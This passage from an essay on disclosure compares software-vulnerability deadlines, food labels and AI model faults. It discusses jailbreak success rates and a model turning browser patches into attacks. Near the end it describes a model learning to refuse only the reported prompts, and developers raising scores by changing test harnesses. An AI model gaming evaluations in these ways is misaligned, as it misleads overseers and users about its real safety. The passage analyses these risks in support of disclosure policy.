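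Public announcement brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that firms had put defences in place earlier, since attackers give up on a method that has stopped working. That is plausible, though the alerts record only attacks, not defences.

Publicly announcing a vulnerability also did more harm when finders were reporting many others, possibly because attackers take advantage of periods when defenders are busy.

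### Choosing a deadline

Someone who finds a software vulnerability can give the vendor a protected period to patch it, then publish when the period ends. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu analyse this approach for a discloser acting in the public interest. They show that a vendor left alone typically releases its patch later than would be best for society.

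A toy model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose releasing a patch on day *d* costs the vendor 900/*d*, because a faster repair takes more staff. Until the patch is out, attacks cost the vendor 1 a day while the vulnerability is secret and 4 a day once it is public.

If nobody ever publishes, the vendor's total cost is 900/*d* + *d*. This is lowest on day 30, when the patch costs 30 and attacks have cost another 30. With immediate publication, the total is 900/*d* + 4*d*, which is lowest on day 15. The vendor finishes the patch in half the time, but attacks do twice as much damage, 60 instead of 30, because they cost 4 a day for 15 days.

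With a 20-day deadline, the vendor would still like to wait until day 30, but attacks cost 4 a day after the deadline. It therefore patches on day 20, when attacks have cost only 20.

Customers also suffer from attacks. The last column assumes that they lose as much as the vendor does.

| Rule | Patch released | Cost of the patch | Vendor's losses from attacks | Total, including customers' losses |
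|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | Day 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Publication after 20 days | Day 20 | 45 | 20 | 85 |
| Publication after 10 days | Day 15 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Immediate publication | Day 15 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

The vendor would choose no publication, because it loses 60 that way and 65 under the 20-day deadline. The 20-day deadline is better only when customers' losses are counted too. A 10-day deadline is too short, because the vendor misses it and leaves everyone exposed for five days.

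In the 20-day case, the threat of publication produces the benefit, since the patch comes out before attackers learn anything new. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the face-analysis companies a similar warning.

The best deadline depends on things a finder usually doesn't know, such as how much more common attacks become after publication. If they became no more common, there would be no reason to wait. A rushed patch may fail, but Arora, Telang and Xu find that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better one. In their analysis, the finder can set a shorter deadline when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature, but this can harm the users who can't.

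In the toy model, attacks stop on the day the vendor releases the patch. This is optimistic, because users still have to install it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

### What changed as AI began to find vulnerabilities

The patch and honeypot studies describe the early 2000s. In a November 2026 preprint, Lbath and colleagues updated parts of that record by measuring whether the time to fix or attack a vulnerability had changed as AI systems became able to find vulnerabilities without human help.

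The number of new entries in the CVE catalogue more than doubled in 2026, but the time measures barely changed.

| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entries, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Median days from report to patch, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 each year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median days for Chrome to fix outsiders' reports | 50 in 2020–2023; 44 in 2025 | 36 to 45 |
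| Median days from CVE entry to official listing as attacked | 2 to 5 each year since 2022 | 2 to 5, for entries up to mid-July |
| Median days from CVE entry to public attack code | 1 to 2 in 2020–2025 | 5 |

The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, gives vendors 120 days to fix a vulnerability before it publishes the details. The median time to a fix is slightly shorter than that, which is consistent with vendors working to the deadline. This could also explain why the median has stayed so steady, since vendors that become able to fix vulnerabilities faster may use the time saved for other work. The median excludes unfixed vulnerabilities, so it would not show an increase in their number. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixes.

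Attack times are also hard to interpret. The US government's list includes only vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of an attack, and the researchers counted only those listed within 90 days. The security company Mandiant, using a different measure, found that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, meaning attacks typically began before the patch. Most of the drop happened before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

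Lbath and colleagues suggest that the times may have held steady either because defenders handled many more reports at the same pace or because attackers are not yet using AI widely. The records can't show which explanation is right. The records also don't compare publication with secrecy, so they neither support nor undermine the earlier finding that publication speeds up patches.

The survey does show that sending a report is not enough. Vendors and open-source maintainers fixed 93% of the reports from Google's Project Zero and 94% of those from Big Sleep, Google's AI system. They fixed a much smaller share of the reports that arrived in bulk. By November they had fixed 25% of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed for Anthropic, and 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. Recipients had less time to work through the recent reports, and the programmes cover different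 software, so how a report is sent explains only part of the gap, if any. Still, overworked volunteers can't write patches faster just because a report comes with a deadline.

AI could also make long protected periods less safe. Secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the vulnerability in the meantime, and an older estimate put the chance that someone else will at about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same vulnerability in PHP, a language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug discovered with a language model as already public. In the toy model, more frequent rediscovery would raise the daily loss before publication and so shorten the best deadline.

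Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has turned public browser patches into working attacks within hours, whereas attackers in the honeypot study took 16 days on average. The Mythos result was a demonstration, and attack records don't yet show a similar speedup.

### Food labels, shoppers and manufacturers

A food label can improve diets if shoppers choose different products or manufacturers change their recipes. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a 2025 modelling study for England, treats these two effects separately. A new recipe can help people who never read the label, and a safer model can likewise help people who never read its card.

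The study's estimates for shoppers come from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. Traffic-light labels, which colour each nutrient red, amber or green, reduced the energy in the packaged food people bought by 6.5% compared with no label. Warnings such as "high in sugar" reduced it by 12.9%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 1.9% to 11.1% for traffic lights and 8.0% to 17.9% for warnings. The modellers assumed that the effect lasts, because they found no evidence on how it changes over time.

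*Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a 2023 systematic review, found 26 articles on whether labels led manufacturers to change their recipes. The most common changes were reductions in salt, sugar and calories.

The type of label seems to have affected whether recipes changed. Two studies looked at labels that give figures without rating them as good or bad, and neither found any effect on recipes. All but one of the articles on labels that interpret the figures, for example with colours or stars, found some change, though its size varied. In one comparison, salt fell steadily only in products with traffic-light labels, and not in those that gave the same kind of information as a share of a daily guideline amount.

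Two studies are too few to show that plain figures never work, but the pattern makes sense. A manufacturer has more to fear from a red mark that every shopper understands than from a number that few will interpret. Most model cards resemble the plain figures, because a reader who finds a refusal rate of 81% may not know whether that is good.

Voluntary labels also reach few products at first. Ni Mhurchu, Eyles and Choi (2017), in *Effects of a Voluntary Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling System on Packaged Food Reformulation*, surveyed New Zealand supermarkets two years after the country introduced a star rating for foods. Only 807 of 15,357 products (5.3%) carried the stars. Labelled products had improved more than unlabelled ones in energy, salt and fibre, but a later study, *Nutritional Content, Labelling and Marketing of Breakfast Cereals on the Belgian Market*, describes the differences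 as rather small.

Low uptake limits the total effect. If the labelled 5.3% of products each had 5% less salt and nothing else changed, the average salt content of all products would fall by less than 0.3%. Manufacturers also choose which products to label, and may pick those whose recipes they were already improving. Disclosure theory predicts that the worst products will stay unlabelled.

A law removes that choice, but companies may wait until it applies before changing their products, much as a software vendor waits for its deadline. The Belgian study cites research on 17 kinds of food in Chile in the year before a compulsory labelling law took effect in 2016. Manufacturers had changed little, and no nutrient had fallen by more than 5%.

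### How far this applies to AI

Some AI faults are ordinary software vulnerabilities. Whisper Leak, for example, was a weakness in how companies delivered a model's answers, and the providers that fixed it did not have to retrain the model. The evidence on patches applies fairly directly to such cases.

Patching applies less well to a model's behaviour. A programmer can often trace a software vulnerability to a few lines of code and replace them. A model's tendency to comply with misleading requests is spread across its parameters, so there is no single line to correct. More training can make the failure rarer, but the developer has to measure by how much, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

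Suppose a kind of jailbreak works on 2% of attempts, and new training cuts this to 0.5%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once before the change and a 39% chance after it. The developer can truthfully report a fourfold improvement, although this attacker's chance of success has only about halved. A record of when the "fix" was made would be of little use without the failure rates before and after it.

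One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 software security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. But a software vendor can often rerun the original attack to confirm that it no longer works. An AI model might learn to refuse the reported prompts and little else, so its developer also needs to test new prompts of the same kind.

Retraining can also damage behaviour that was working. A model trained to refuse more requests about poisons may start refusing to help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. Software patches sometimes break other features, but programmers know which lines they changed and can test the parts that depend on them. After retraining, an AI developer has to check the whole range of uses people have for the model. A short disclosure deadline could therefore lead a company to rush out a change that improves the reported number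 but damages other behaviour.

Filters are easier to change than models. They run on the developer's computers, so an update protects every customer at once, whereas companies need months to install ordinary patches. In the toy model, if a fault is published immediately, a filter that costs 100/*d* instead of 900/*d* would be ready on day 5, and attacks would cost 20 instead of 60. Such a quick repair makes early publication less dangerous, which favours shorter deadlines for faults that a filter can catch.

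A filter can still block legitimate requests. It also covers only the developer's own service and the kinds of request it recognises.

Open-weight models differ most from ordinary software. A company that runs a database wants the patch because it is the one under attack. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses. The developer can release a safer model, but the old copies keep working, so the losses in the toy model never stop. Over a year, they total 365 at a daily loss of 1 with secrecy, and 1,460 at a daily loss of 4 after publication.

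This is a good argument for withholding a working jailbreak for an open-weight model, but a poor one for hiding every fault. If a model invents laws or misses abuse of Black children, the people running it usually want better results. They can't repair the model quickly, but once they know about the fault, they can add a check, switch to another model or stop using it for that job. Publication helps software users in the same way when a flaw has a workaround but no patch.

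Food labels depend on measurements that a manufacturer can't easily dispute, which AI mostly lacks. A company that cuts salt by 10% can show this in a laboratory, and the label will reflect it. An AI developer can improve a score by changing the harness or training on similar questions, without making the product better for its users. A traffic-light label for models would need tests that outsiders run under fixed conditions and replace as developers learn to score well on them. Otherwise developers might earn a green light through the same narrow improvement that researchers saw in face analysis.
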